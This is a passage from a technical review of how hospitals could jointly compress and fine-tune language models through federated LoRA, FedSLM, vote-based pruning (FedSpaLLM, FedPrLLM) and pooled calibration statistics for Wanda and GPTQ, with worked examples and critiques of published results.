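In *FedQuad*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared full fine-tuning with LoRA on RoBERTa-large, a relatively small language model. Switching to LoRA cut each participant's message from 1,355 MB to 6 MB. But training still took 17.4 GB of memory with 32 examples at a time, 15.9 GB of it for activations. The time per batch fell by only 30%, from 1,002 to 699 milliseconds.

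They found that a participant can save memory by training adapters only in the layers nearest the output, because the computer doesn't have to store activations from the earlier layers. On a 12-layer version of the model, accuracy rose by 15.8 points as they went from one trained layer to eight, and by only another 0.4 points with all twelve. Smaller batches also save memory. Neither change reduces the memory used by the frozen weights, so hospitals with modest machines need a smaller base model.

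### Training compressed versions with FedSLM

FedSLM, introduced in July 2026, gives participants compressed copies of a model that the server holds at full size. It works as follows:

1. **Compress.** The server uses a form of SVD to replace selected weight matrices with two thin ones, *U* and *V*. It makes versions of several sizes from the same model and sends each participant one that fits its memory.
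2. **Add a core.** A small square matrix Σ goes between the two thin ones, so the layer computes with *U*Σ*V*. The core starts as the identity matrix, which leaves the output unchanged.
3. **Train locally.** Participants train only the cores and keep *U* and *V* fixed. If *U* is 4,096 by 512, the core has about 262,000 numbers, compared with 4.2 million in *U* and *V* together.
4. **Average within each size.** The server averages the cores from participants with the same version, in proportion to their data. It returns the average for another round.
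5. **Average across sizes.** Cores of different sizes don't line up, so the server first multiplies out *U*Σ*V* for each group. This gives matrices of the original dimensions, which it can average.
6. **Transfer back.** The server runs unlabelled text through the averaged model and trains the full model to match its predictions.

Step 4 avoids the problem with averaging LoRA matrices. Because *U* and *V* are the same throughout a group, multiplying out the average core gives exactly the average of the multiplied-out matrices.

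The transfer in step 6 could also pass on errors from compression. FedSLM therefore trains the full model partly to match the averaged model's predictions and partly to preserve its own confident predictions. Giving the two goals equal weight raised the average score from 69.9% to 71.0% when participants had similar data, and from 67.8% to 68.2% when they didn't.

The main language experiments used ten simulated participants. Three had a smaller compressed version of LLaMA-2-7B, four had a larger one and three had the full model. The medical tests used twenty participants. The figures below are average accuracies over nine multiple-choice benchmarks, two of them medical.

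| Model | Memory | Before training | After training, similar data | After training, uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller compressed version | 6.8 GB | 46.3% | 62.2% | 59.7% |
| Larger compressed version | 7.8 GB | 51.9% | 64.0% | 61.5% |
| Full model with ordinary federated LoRA | 13.5 GB | 57.3% | 64.0% | 62.2% |
| Full model after FedSLM's transfer | 13.5 GB | 57.3% | 71.0% | 68.2% |

The compressed versions needed between half and three-fifths of the full model's memory. After training on the benchmarks' subject matter, they beat the full model, which had not had that training, so the result doesn't show that compression improved them. A fairer comparison is with ordinary federated LoRA on the full model, which the larger compressed version matched when data were similar.

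FedSLM's final model scored well above ordinary federated LoRA. However, the LoRA runs included only the participants that could hold the full model, while FedSLM also learned from the other participants and the server's text. The main results include no pooled or local-only training, so they don't show how much of the gain came from cooperation, or whether one hospital could have trained the small version just as well by itself.

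FedSLM mainly produces a full-size model on the server. Hospitals might care more about the trained compressed versions, because all hospitals using the same size end up with the same small model. They could stop after step 4, and then the server would need no text of its own.

Steps 5 and 6 are for a federation that also wants a better large model. Whoever runs the server must own the full model, be able to train it and have suitable unlabelled text. A hospital running the server might use its own notes. An outside company would need public or synthetic text, which may not resemble clinical notes closely enough to transfer what the small models learned at the hospitals.

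### Compressing first or fine-tuning first

Hospitals can fine-tune the full model together and compress the result, or compress the model and then fine-tune the small version. If they fine-tune first, they can add the finished adapter to the weights and make several smaller versions, one for each hospital's hardware. However, every hospital then needs enough memory for the full model, and compression may remove some of what the training achieved.

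Compressing the model before training lowers the memory that training needs and lets training correct for the damage from compression. FedSLM's results suggest that training can correct much of this damage. Before training, the smaller compressed version scored 11.0 points below the full model. After training on similar data, it scored 1.8 points below the full model trained with federated LoRA. The comparison is rough because the two models learned from different participants. FedSLM also didn't test compressing the full model after fine-tuning, so its results don't show which order produces the better small model.

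A simpler way to compress the model first is to quantise it, as in QLoRA, which trains adapters on top of a 4-bit model. *Federated Foundation Language Model Post-Training Should Focus on Open Models* (Agrawal and Mayer, 2025) cites memory needs of about 5 GB for a model with seven billion weights and 10 GB for one with 13 billion. Li and colleagues probably did something similar in their clinical experiments with LLaMA-3.1-8B, because running their model took 6.79 GB, less than its weights would occupy at 8 bits each. All the hospitals should use the same quantised file, because an adapter learns to correct the particular weights beneath it.

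Hospitals that compress the model first must also decide whether to merge the adapter into it. Adding *BA* to a pruned or quantised matrix generally undoes the compression, as averaging can. Keeping the adapter separate is usually better, since it adds only 17 MB to a model of several gigabytes. However, a separate adapter slows the model. In FedSLM's tests, LLaMA-2-13B produced 416 tokens a second without a LoRA adapter and 384 with one. FedSLM's cores avoid this slowdown because multiplying Σ into *U* gives a matrix of the same size as *U*.

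Hospitals that can all run the full model should try both orders on one hospital's data before organising a federation. If some can't, the group can start with QLoRA and turn to FedSLM only if the 4-bit model is still too large or too slow.

### Why the shared model should have open weights

All these methods assume that every hospital can download the model's weights. Agrawal and Mayer argue that federations should require this, and they distinguish four kinds of model. Open-source models come with weights, code and training data under a permissive licence. Open-weight models provide the weights but not the rest. Gray-box models run on a provider's computers and allow limited training, such as fitting an adapter through the provider's interface. Users can only exchange text with black-box models, such as GPT-5 and Claude.

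Their main argument against running the model on a provider's computers is about privacy. Each hospital would have to send the provider the text of its records, which is the exposure that federated learning was supposed to avoid. Hospitals would also lose control over how they train the model and what they may do with it afterwards. A more basic obstacle to compression is that hospitals can't prune, quantise or factorise weights they don't have.

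Agrawal and Mayer acknowledge that closed models often perform better, need no expensive local hardware and have a provider to maintain them. Researchers have also found ways to tune these models in a federation by exchanging prompts instead of weights. Such methods might suit organisations whose text isn't very sensitive, but they don't produce a smaller model.

Open weights are enough for private local training, even if the developer has not published the training data, but the licence still matters. Meta's licence for Llama 3 requires a company to request separate permission if its products have more than 700 million monthly users, while Mistral-7B's Apache 2.0 licence has no such condition. A hospital is unlikely to reach that limit, but it should read the rest of the licence before sharing a compressed version.

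Running an open model locally lets the hospitals choose their own defences, including differentially private training, without depending on a provider's promises. This alone does not make the exchange private, because an attacker may be able to reconstruct training text from LoRA updates.

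## Pruning a shared model from votes or pruned weights

Pruning takes less work from each hospital than fine-tuning does, because the hospital doesn't have to train anything. It runs some of its text through the shared model, marks the weights it would remove and sends the result to the server. One exchange can be enough. But hospitals with different records may mark different weights, so the server needs a rule for combining their choices.

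### How a hospital chooses weights to remove

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, introduced the method called Wanda. It gives each weight a score:

$$S_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert X_j\rVert_2$$

Here *W<sub>ij</sub>* is the weight that connects input *j* to output *i*. The second factor is the norm of that input, which is the square root of the sum of its squared values on the calibration text. Each row of the matrix holds the weights that feed one output. Wanda removes the lowest-scoring share of each row and leaves the other weights unchanged.

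Sun and colleagues measured the damage from pruning with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is about as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. Removing half the weights of LLaMA-7B with Wanda raised its perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, from 5.68 to 7.26. Removing the smallest weights in each layer, regardless of their inputs, raised it to 17.29.

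SparseGPT, by Frantar and Alistarh (2023), also adjusts the weights that remain. Suppose two inputs always have the same value and their weights are 0.5 and 0.3. Removing the second weight and raising the first to 0.8 leaves the output unchanged. SparseGPT looks for substitutions of this kind. It estimates the error from removing weight *j* as

$$\varepsilon_j=\frac{w_j^2}{[H^{-1}]_{jj}}$$

where *H* is a table that records how strongly each pair of inputs varies together. It removes the weights with the smallest errors and changes the others to compensate. Sun and colleagues show that if *H* contained only each input's own strength, and nothing about pairs, this error would be the square of the Wanda score.

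The extra information takes longer to compute. Scoring the weights of LLaMA-7B took 0.54 seconds with Wanda and 203 seconds with SparseGPT, not counting the time to run the text through the model. SparseGPT also needs more text to match Wanda. With a single passage of 2,048 tokens, the pruned LLaMA-7B had a perplexity of 10.22 with SparseGPT and 7.46 with Wanda. With 128 passages, both methods reached 7.26.

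### When two hospitals mark different weights

Suppose one output has four weights and two hospitals each use Wanda to remove half of them.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Input norm at the first hospital | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Score at the first hospital | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Input norm at the second hospital | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
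| Score at the second hospital | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Votes to remove | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Score on the pooled records | 1.13 | 2.06 | 1.24 | 0.28 |

Both hospitals remove weight 4. The first also removes weight 2, and the second removes weight 3. The server is set to remove two weights, but weights 2 and 3 have one vote each, so the votes don't determine which one to remove along with weight 4.

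With the pooled records, Wanda would remove weight 1, which neither hospital marked. Weight 1 matters moderately at both hospitals, while weights 2 and 3 each matter a lot at one of them. A mask doesn't record the size of these differences, but the hospitals could preserve it by sending the sums behind the scores, which the next section covers.

Real matrices have thousands of weights per row, and federations may have more than two members. Ties and missed weights then affect a smaller share of the decisions, and experiments are needed to show how much they matter.

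### FedSpaLLM: returning the pruned weights

Bai, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FedSpaLLM*, presented what they describe as the first framework for pruning large language models in a federation. A round has four steps:

1. The server sends each participant the layers it should prune.
2. Each participant prunes them with SparseGPT on its own text. It returns its mask and the weights that remain, which SparseGPT has adjusted.
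3. The server averages each weight over the participants that kept it.
4. The server removes more weights, starting with those that the most participants removed, until the model reaches the target sparsity.

Step 3 replaces plain federated averaging, which would count the zeros. In the example, plain averaging would turn weight 2 from 0.5 into 0.25 and weight 3 from 0.3 into 0.15, although neither hospital wanted a half-size weight. FedSpaLLM divides by the number of participants that kept the weight:

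$$w_j=\frac{\sum_k (1-M_j^k)\,w_j^k}{\sum_k (1-M_j^k)}$$

Here *M<sub>j</sub><sup>k</sup>* is 1 if participant *k* removed weight *j* and 0 if it kept it. If every participant removed the weight, it stays at zero. Weights 2 and 3 keep their values of 0.5 and 0.3.

This average alone removes too few weights, because a weight is removed only if every participant removed it. In the example, three of the four weights remain when the target was two. In step 4, which the paper calls mask expansion, the server removes more weights in order of votes until it reaches the target. With SparseGPT, a hospital that kept weight 2 adjusted its other weights on the assumption that weight 2 would remain, so those adjustments no longer fit if the server removes it.

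Layer sampling saves computation and bandwidth for participants with weaker computers. The server picks a random subset of layers for each participant, with the number of layers proportional to the participant's computing capacity. The participant prunes only those layers and uses the original weights for the rest. But fewer participants then vote on each layer. If four hospitals each pruned a random half of LLaMA-2-7B's 32 layers, each layer would get two votes on average, and about two layers would get none. The server would have to assign the layers so that each gets at least one vote.

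Bai and colleagues offer a proof that sampling layers gives, on average, the same model as having every participant prune every layer. Each layer's expected contribution includes the probability that a participant samples it, but the final step of the proof drops this factor without explanation. The proof also treats the result as an average, although choosing the weights with the most votes is not averaging. The paper reports no separate test of layer sampling, so its effect on quality is unknown.

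### FedSpaLLM's results

The experiments used 4, 8 or 16 participants with 32 passages each. The models were LLaMA-2-7B and two small, older models from Meta, OPT-125m and OPT-1.3b. The table gives WikiText2 perplexity for LLaMA-2-7B. The local-only figure is the average perplexity of the participants' own pruned models.

| Weights removed | Local-only, 4 participants | Federated, 4 participants | Federated, 8 participants | Federated, 16 participants |
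|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.13 | 6.71 | 6.70 | 6.75 |
| 60% | 10.71 | 9.02 | 9.09 | 9.33 |
| 70% | 31.60 | 20.14 | 21.18 | 25.09 |
| 80% | 124.59 | 119.21 | 117.73 | 115.91 |

The largest gain that looks useful is at 70% sparsity, where federation with four participants cut perplexity from 31.60 to 20.14. But the unpruned model has a perplexity of about 5, so the federated model is still badly damaged. At 80%, both versions are useless. Gains on the two OPT models were usually small, such as a drop from 37.87 to 37.65 on OPT-125m at 50% sparsity. In one case federation did worse than local-only pruning, with a perplexity of 27.89 against 27.18 for OPT-1.3b with eight participants on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text.

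Bai and colleagues attribute the gains to the shared model effectively using a larger calibration sample. The results at 70% don't fit this explanation well. Going from 4 participants to 16 raised the total from 128 passages to 512, yet perplexity rose from 20.14 to 25.09. Mask expansion may be part of the reason. With more participants, fewer weights are removed by all of them, so the server has to delete more weights that some participants had kept.

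The paper also has no pooled baseline, so it is hard to judge how much of the available gain federation captured. Results from Sun and colleagues allow a rough comparison, though their set-up may differ in other ways. They pruned half of LLaMA-2-7B with SparseGPT and got 6.62 from 32 passages and 6.53 from 128. One participant's amount of text was therefore enough to beat FedSpaLLM's federated result of 6.71. At 60% pruning, FedSpaLLM did better, with 9.02 against 9.58 for Sun and colleagues using 128 passages. Together, these results don't settle whether federation matches pooling.

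### FedPrLLM: returning only the masks

In FedPrLLM, the method of Guo and colleagues, each participant computes a mask with Wanda and sends only the mask, which is far smaller than a set of pruned weights. The server adds up the masks and removes the weights with the most votes for removal from the original model. Guo and colleagues tested the method on six LLaMA models and compared several versions of it, using 64 participants with two passages each.

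**Counting votes across the whole layer works well.** The server can prune the weights with the most votes in a whole layer, in each row or in each column. On LLaMA-7B at 50% sparsity, counting by layer and by row gave similar perplexities (7.32 and 7.30), while counting by column gave 1,524. A column contains all the weights on one input. Wanda removes most of the weights on weak inputs and few on strong ones, so removing half of every column probably destroys weights that hardly any participant voted to prune.

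Counting by row is reliable only if the participants also pruned by row. When Guo and colleagues had participants compare weights across the whole layer instead, counting by row on the server gave 31.85 and counting by layer gave 7.98. Counting by layer worked in every combination they tried.

When the participants themselves compared weights by column, the calibration text had no effect, because all the weights in a column share one input norm and only their size affects the ranking. Local-only, pooled and federated pruning therefore all gave 8.86 on LLaMA-7B. This is worse than Wanda, but the method needs no records. On LLaMA-3-8B the method was useless, giving 83.67.

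**Shrinking the surviving weights raised perplexity.** The vote counts also show how close each surviving weight came to removal. Guo and colleagues tried multiplying each one by the share of participants that had kept it, so a weight that 10 of 100 participants voted to remove shrank to 0.9 of its value. Perplexity rose from 7.32 to 7.48, worse than the 7.44 from local-only pruning.

Pruning all layers after a single exchange worked about as well as having the participants agree on each layer before scoring the next. The layer-by-layer version accounts for how pruning one layer changes the inputs to the next, but for LLaMA-7B it would take 32 exchanges instead of one. Perplexity on that model was 7.30 layer by layer and 7.32 with a single exchange. On LLaMA-3-8B the single exchange was slightly better, at 11.02 against 11.12.

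### How much the votes recover

Guo and colleagues included pooled and local-only baselines. These are the WikiText2 results for LLaMA-7B, which has a perplexity of 5.67 before pruning. The federated figures use a single exchange, counting by layer, and no shrinking of the surviving weights.

| Weights removed | Pooled | Federated | Local-only | Share of the local-only loss that federation recovered |
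|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.25 | 7.32 | 7.44 | 7% |
| 60% | 10.71 | 10.76 | 11.70 | 16% |
| 70% | 87.42 | 83.12 | 104.15 | 21% |

Local-only pruning at 50% raised perplexity by 1.77 points. Federated pruning reduced that increase by 0.12, and pooling all the text would have reduced it by only 0.19, so voting provided most of the small benefit of pooling. The pattern was similar for LLaMA-3-8B, whose perplexity rose from 7.46 before pruning to 11.00 with pooled pruning, 11.02 with federated pruning and 11.39 with local-only pruning.

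The last column of the table rises with sparsity, but the models also get much worse. At 70% sparsity, no version of LLaMA-7B was usable. The pooled and local-only baselines and the best voting methods had perplexities between about 82 and 104, and shrinking the surviving weights raised perplexity above 136. The larger LLaMA-30B degraded less, but its perplexity still rose from 4.10 before pruning to 18.73 with federation and 23.29 without.

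Even the small gain at 50% depends on how little text each participant had. Sun and colleagues pruned LLaMA-7B and got a perplexity of 7.27 with 16 passages and 7.26 with 128. Across five random samples of text, the result varied by only about 0.01. A hospital with 16 passages, or about 33,000 tokens, would therefore gain almost nothing from more text of the same kind. Guo and colleagues gave each participant two passages. They also split the same 128 passages among 2 to 64 participants, and federation beat local-only pruning each time, but real hospitals would have far more text than any of these participants.

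Fine-tuning after pruning recovers more performance than voting does. Sun and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter on the half-pruned LLaMA-7B for 12 hours on one graphics processor, using public web text and keeping the mask fixed. Perplexity fell from 7.26 to 6.84, more than three times the gain from voting. Training all the weights instead, for three days on four processors, lowered it to 5.98. The hospitals may therefore gain more from jointly fine-tuning a pruned model than from jointly choosing its mask.

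### Comparing the two methods

Guo and colleagues describe FedSpaLLM as averaging the pruned models with ordinary federated averaging. They treat it as a version of their own method that prunes layer by layer and shrinks the surviving weights, and conclude that it is not the best choice. But FedSpaLLM's formula leaves the zeros out of the average so that the weights don't shrink. Guo and colleagues' finding that shrinking hurts supports Bai and colleagues' reason for avoiding it. FedSpaLLM's appendix may have caused some of the confusion, because its proof about layer sampling does average over all participants.

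If the participants used Wanda, FedSpaLLM and FedPrLLM would produce nearly the same model. Wanda doesn't change the weights it keeps, so averaging over the participants that kept a weight returns its original value. FedSpaLLM's mask expansion then removes the weights with the most votes for removal across the layer, as FedPrLLM does. The main difference is that FedSpaLLM's participants use SparseGPT and send back adjusted weights.

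Those adjustments seem to matter most at high sparsity. With 70% of LLaMA-2-7B's weights removed, FedSpaLLM's four-participant model had a perplexity of 20.14, while FedPrLLM's had 70.92. The studies differ in other ways, including the number of participants and the amount of text, but Sun and colleagues saw a similar effect on LLaMA-7B without federation. Adding an adjustment step to Wanda cut perplexity from 84.50 to 29.65 at 70% sparsity but made no difference at 50%.

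Masks are therefore the better choice for removing about half the weights. They are smaller, they need no averaging, and participants never send weights adjusted to fit their records. A mask still depends on those records, and a later section covers what it could reveal. At higher sparsity, sending adjusted weights might be worth the larger message.

Hospitals that combine software from both projects also need to check the mask format, because a 1 means "removed" in FedPrLLM and "kept" in FedSpaLLM and SparseGPT. A hospital that used the wrong convention would vote to remove the weights it meant to keep. At 50% sparsity, counting the ones wouldn't catch the mistake, because half the entries are ones in both a correct mask and an inverted one.

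### Would different records change the result?

Neither study tested participants with different kinds of data, the situation in which a federation would be most useful. Both took all their calibration text from C4 and divided it among the participants at random, so every participant had a small sample of the same kind of text. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their mask expansion may need refinement when participants' data differ greatly. Both studies also measured only perplexity on public text, not performance on tasks.

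Experiments without federation suggest that different records would produce different masks. *What We Keep of What We Forget* (2026) pruned whole experts and found that changing the calibration text affected which experts were removed far more than drawing a new sample of the same kind of text. After calibration on school mathematics problems, three models with a quarter of their experts removed scored 46.3, 37.8 and 73.8 on such problems, against 45.5, 37.5 and 73.8 before pruning. The comparison of calibration texts used only one mathematics sample, and the general sample was about three times as large. *Iterative Structured Pruning for Large Language Models with Multi-Domain Calibration* (2026) argues that text from one field biases pruning towards that field, so it pools ordinary language, code and mathematics.

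Pooling helps in such cases because the combined sample represents every field, which a vote might not do. Suppose nine general hospitals and one children's hospital prune a model together, and the children's hospital depends on a weight that the others hardly use. Nine of the ten vote to remove it. The shared model could then be worse for the children's hospital than one it pruned by itself, even if average performance across all ten improved.

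Other ways of combining the participants' choices might protect the minority. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) prunes neurons using text from eleven fields, all held in one place. One of its rules adds up each neuron's importance scores across the fields. The other puts each field's scores on a common scale and takes the neuron's highest, so a neuron that matters a lot in one field is likely to survive. In the four-weight example, adding the two hospitals' scores would remove weights 3 and 4, while the highest-score rule would remove weights 1 and 4, as pooling does. Both rules need the scores, which participants don't send in a vote.

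The closest federated experiments with uneven data concern other problems:

- *SMELL* (2026) fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on Wikipedia text that the researchers had split unevenly among devices. Each device chose which tokens to use in training, and its choices overlapped with a central selection by only 0.20 to 0.46. Using the local choices appeared less effective in eight of nine experiments. These masks select tokens, though, not weights.
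- *FedFit* (2026) trains a model that is sparse throughout, and it reports accuracy about 3.8% higher than the strongest alternative on image tasks. Its language experiment used a small GPT-2 model and a collection of simple stories. It doesn't prune a finished model.
- *Federated Foundation Models Fine-Tuning with Heterogeneous Compressed Clients* tested uneven medical data, but only in training models that the server had already compressed.

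No published experiment appears to have tested votes or pruned weights from participants with genuinely different private records. Hospitals could get an early indication of how much such differences affect pruning by comparing their masks. *Deriving Coding-Specific Sub-Models from LLMs using Resource-Efficient Pruning* compares masks made with calibration text from different fields, using the Jaccard distance for each layer. This distance is 1 minus the ratio of the number of weights both masks keep to the number at least one keeps. Identical masks have a distance of 0, and two random masks that each keep half the weights have a distance of about 0.67.

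Each hospital should also compare two masks made from different samples of its own records. If masks from two hospitals differ hardly more than masks from one, the hospitals' records lead to much the same pruning and a vote adds little. If they differ much more, each hospital should test the jointly pruned model on its own set-aside tasks, because the vote may have removed weights that matter only for its patients' records.

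## Pruning and quantising from pooled calibration statistics

The hospitals can send calibration statistics instead of votes. These are the sums that pruning and quantisation methods use to make their decisions. For several common methods, the server can add the hospitals' sums together and reach the same decision as it would with all the records in one place.

### Column sums for Wanda

Wanda needs the norm of each input, and the square of that norm is a sum over calibration tokens. If input *j* has the value *x<sub>jt</sub>* on token *t*, then

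$$\lVert X_j\rVert_2^2=\sum_{k}\;\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{hospital }k}x_{jt}^2$$

A hospital can compute the inner sum from its own text and send one total per input. The server adds the hospitals' totals, takes square roots and multiplies by the weights, which it already has.

In the earlier four-weight example, the first hospital's input norms were 1, 1, 4 and 2, so it sends their squares, 1, 1, 16 and 4. The second sends 1, 16, 1 and 4. The server computes the pooled scores from the totals, 2, 17, 17 and 8, and removes weights 1 and 4 without having to break a tie.

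Sums can also protect an outnumbered hospital, like the children's hospital that nine general hospitals outvoted. Suppose the server has to remove one of two equal weights. At each general hospital, the sum of squares is 1 for the first weight's input and 4 for the second's. At the children's hospital, it is 400 for the first and 4 for the second. The totals are 409 and 40, so Wanda keeps the first weight, which a vote would remove. If the children's hospital had sent 30 instead of 400, the totals would have been 39 and 40, and Wanda would have removed the first weight.

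Hospitals that run more text have larger sums and so more influence, just as they would if they pooled their records. The hospitals can prevent this by agreeing to each use the same number of tokens.

### Product matrices for SparseGPT and GPTQ

SparseGPT and the quantisation method GPTQ adjust some weights to make up for changes to others, so they need to know which inputs vary together. They get this from one matrix:

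$$H=XX^{\top}=\sum_k X_kX_k^{\top}$$

Each column of *X* holds a layer's inputs for one token. The entry of *H* for inputs *i* and *j* is their product, summed over all the tokens, so the hospitals' *H* matrices add up to the pooled *H*. The diagonal of *H* contains the sums of squares that Wanda uses.

Suppose an output has two weights, 0.5 and 0.3. The first hospital's text has two tokens, with inputs (1, 1) and (2, 2). The second hospital's text has one token, with inputs (1, −1). The matrices are

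$$\begin{pmatrix}5&5\\5&5\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}6&4\\4&6\end{pmatrix}$$

If SparseGPT removes the 0.3 weight, the best correction adds 0.3 times the off-diagonal entry divided by the top-left one to the other weight. If each hospital used only its own matrix, the first would raise the remaining weight to 0.8 and the second would lower it to 0.2. Averaging those gives 0.5, the original weight, so the corrections cancel. The summed matrix gives 0.5 + 0.3 × 4/6 = 0.7. Across the three tokens, the squared error in the output is 0.30 with a weight of 0.7 and 0.54 with a weight of 0.5. FedSpaLLM has this weakness because its server averages weights that participants have already adjusted.

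GPTQ makes similar corrections for rounding. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, round the weights in each row one at a time and change the weights still to come by

$$\delta=-\frac{w_q-\mathrm{quant}(w_q)}{[H^{-1}]_{qq}}\,H^{-1}_{:,q}$$

Here *w<sub>q</sub>* is the weight being rounded and quant(*w<sub>q</sub>*) is its rounded value. The text affects the rounding only through *H*, so a server with the model and the summed matrices can do all of it.

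Calibration text matters more at lower precision. OPT-6.7B, an older Meta model, had a perplexity of 10.86 before compression. At 4 bits, GPTQ raised it to 11.39, and plain rounding, which needs no text, raised it to 12.10. At 3 bits, GPTQ raised it to 14.86 and plain rounding to about 5,800. The GPTQ runs used 128 passages of public web text, not private records.

The server can use the same matrices to prune and quantise together. Frantar and Alistarh did both in a single pass over OPT-175B, removing half the weights and storing the rest at 4 bits. Perplexity was 8.29, compared with 8.68 for 3-bit GPTQ, which takes the same space. If the hospitals compute their matrices on the original model, the server can try several sparsity levels and bit widths without asking them to run their text again, whereas a mask works for only one sparsity level.

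### Every participant must run the same earlier layers

The sums match the pooled ones only if the hospitals run their text through identical models. Wanda, SparseGPT and GPTQ normally compress a model from the first layer to the last, and each layer's inputs come from the compressed layers before it. If each hospital prunes its own copy this way, the second layer's inputs come from a different model at each hospital, and the summed statistics no longer correspond to any pooled calculation. Guo and colleagues had each participant do this in the single-exchange version of FedPrLLM, so replacing the masks with sums would not be enough to reproduce their pooled baseline.

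There are two ways to meet the condition:

- **One pass through the original model.** Every hospital runs its text through the uncompressed model and sends all its sums at once. The totals are exact, but they don't account for how compressing one layer changes the inputs to the next.
- **One exchange per layer.** The server combines the sums for a layer, and the hospitals compress that layer identically before they run their text through it. This reproduces the usual pooled procedure, but it takes as many exchanges as voting layer by layer.

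With Wanda, the server only has to return the totals, because every hospital can compute the same mask from them. With GPTQ, it returns the quantised layer, which is about 100 MB at 4 bits for LLaMA-7B.

Frantar and colleagues report a noticeable improvement from using inputs that have passed through the already quantised layers. Guo and colleagues found that exchanging masks layer by layer made almost no difference, but neither version they tested used inputs from the unpruned model. A hospital can compress the model both ways with public text to find out which option it needs.

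### How large the messages are

Each layer of LLaMA-7B has seven weight matrices but only four different sets of inputs, because some matrices share them. Three sets have 4,096 inputs and one has 11,008. The number of values per layer is:

- **Column sums:** 3 × 4,096 + 11,008 = 23,296.
- **Mask:** 4 × 4,096² + 3 × 4,096 × 11,008 ≈ 202.4 million bits, one for each weight.
- **Product matrices:** 3 × (4,096 × 4,097)/2 + (11,008 × 11,009)/2 ≈ 85.8 million. The matrices are symmetric, so the hospitals need to send only the diagonal and one half.

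The table multiplies these by 32 layers and uses 32 bits for each sum or product. The last column assumes an upload speed of 12.5 MB a second.

| Message | Values in total | Size | Upload time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column sums | 745,472 | 3 MB | Under a second |
| Mask | 6.48 billion bits | 0.81 GB | About a minute |
| Product matrices | 2.74 billion | 11 GB | About 15 minutes |

For Wanda, column sums take about 1/270 of the space of a mask and reproduce the pooled decision, which a mask only approximates. This comparison doesn't cover what the sums reveal about the records. SparseGPT and GPTQ need product matrices, which are nearly as large as the model's 16-bit weights (13 GB). Hospitals can manage one upload of that size, but they would need a reason to prefer either method to one with smaller uploads.

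### Where people already add up these statistics

Engineers already use this property to speed up compression. vLLM's *Distributed Oneshot* describes a feature of LLM Compressor, an open-source compression tool, that splits the calibration text among several graphics processors. For GPTQ, each processor computes a product matrix from its share of the text. For each part of the model, one processor adds up the matrices, quantises that part and sends the result to the others. Quantising Llama-3-8B took 745 seconds on one processor and 264 seconds on four, with no visible loss of accuracy (scores of 0.707 and 0.718 respectively). The feature saves time on one organisation's computers but does not keep data private.

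Small numerical errors can also matter. According to Red Hat (2026), an earlier version of the tool kept a running average of the product matrix and rescaled it with every new batch. The new version adds up the matrices and divides once at the end. Individual entries usually changed by less than 0.001%, yet Llama-3-8B's score on school mathematics problems rose from about 0.67 to 0.71. Hospitals should therefore send sums and token counts rather than averages. Storing the matrices at 16 bits would halve the upload, but it could change entries by up to 0.05%, so hospitals should test it first. The noise needed for a privacy guarantee could also change entries enough to affect the model's accuracy.

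Analytic federated learning uses similar sums to train a classifier. As *Single-Round Scalable Analytic Federated Learning* (2025) describes it, participants run their records through a frozen, pretrained model and fit only one linear layer on top. If *Y* holds the correct labels and each row of *X* holds the features of one record, the best-fitting layer is

$$W=\Big(\sum_k X_k^{\top}X_k\Big)^{-1}\sum_k X_k^{\top}Y_k$$

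when the combined matrix has an inverse. Both sums add up across participants, so the server can get the pooled solution in one round, however unevenly the records are divided. *FedHiP* (2025) has each participant send a locally fitted layer along with a slightly modified product matrix, from which the server can recover what it needs. *Partition-Invariant Federated Class-Incremental Learning via Closed-Form Aggregation of Sufficient Statistics* (2026) proves that its own version matches the pooled solution, provided that the arithmetic is exact and the participants don't shorten their matrices by dropping small components. These methods meet the same-layers condition automatically because the frozen model never changes.

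The method described here follows from the published formulas, but no published experiment appears to have compressed a language model across organisations by adding up calibration statistics. For Wanda with one exchange per layer, the result should equal the pooled baseline, which beat voting by only 0.07 in perplexity when Guo and colleagues pruned half of LLaMA-7B. Every participant in that test had similar data, and the gap could be wider when the records differ. Researchers could check this without a federation by giving simulated participants text from different fields and comparing voting with summing.

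### Ranges and thresholds that don't add up

As well as quantising weights, some methods round activations, the signals passing through the model, to 8 bits or fewer. If the rounding scale is fixed in advance, the server needs the smallest and largest values of each signal. The gap between neighbouring 8-bit levels is then (max − min)/255.

Suppose a signal runs from −2 to 3 at one hospital and from −1 to 12 at another. The server should take the lowest minimum and the highest maximum, which gives the exact pooled range of −2 to 12. Averaging the ranges would give −1.5 to 7.5, and the model would then cut the second hospital's value of 12 down to 7.5. A protocol that reveals only sums to the server can't compute the minimum and maximum directly. The pooled range also lets a single extreme value make the rounding coarser for everyone. Here, the gap between levels at the first hospital grows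 from 0.020 to 0.055.

LLM Compressor combines fixed ranges by taking minima and maxima, but some of its other settings average the ranges. A federation adapting the software would have to check which method its settings use.

Cutting off rare extreme values often gives better results than covering the whole range. The survey *Quantization in Federated Learning* (Ikram, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes choosing the cut-off that minimises the squared rounding error or keeps the distribution of the rounded values close to the original. The best cut-off for the pooled data is generally not the average of the hospitals' own best cut-offs. But the hospitals could agree on a list of candidates and send their total error for each, and the server could add these up across hospitals and pick the candidate with the lowest total. LLM Compressor does this for AWQ, which tries several ways of rescaling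 the weights before rounding. The hospitals could also send histograms with agreed bin boundaries, which the server can add together in the same way.

The simplest solution is to avoid fixed ranges. Hospitals can quantise only the weights, or use software that measures each signal's range while the model runs.

### Quantisation in federated training

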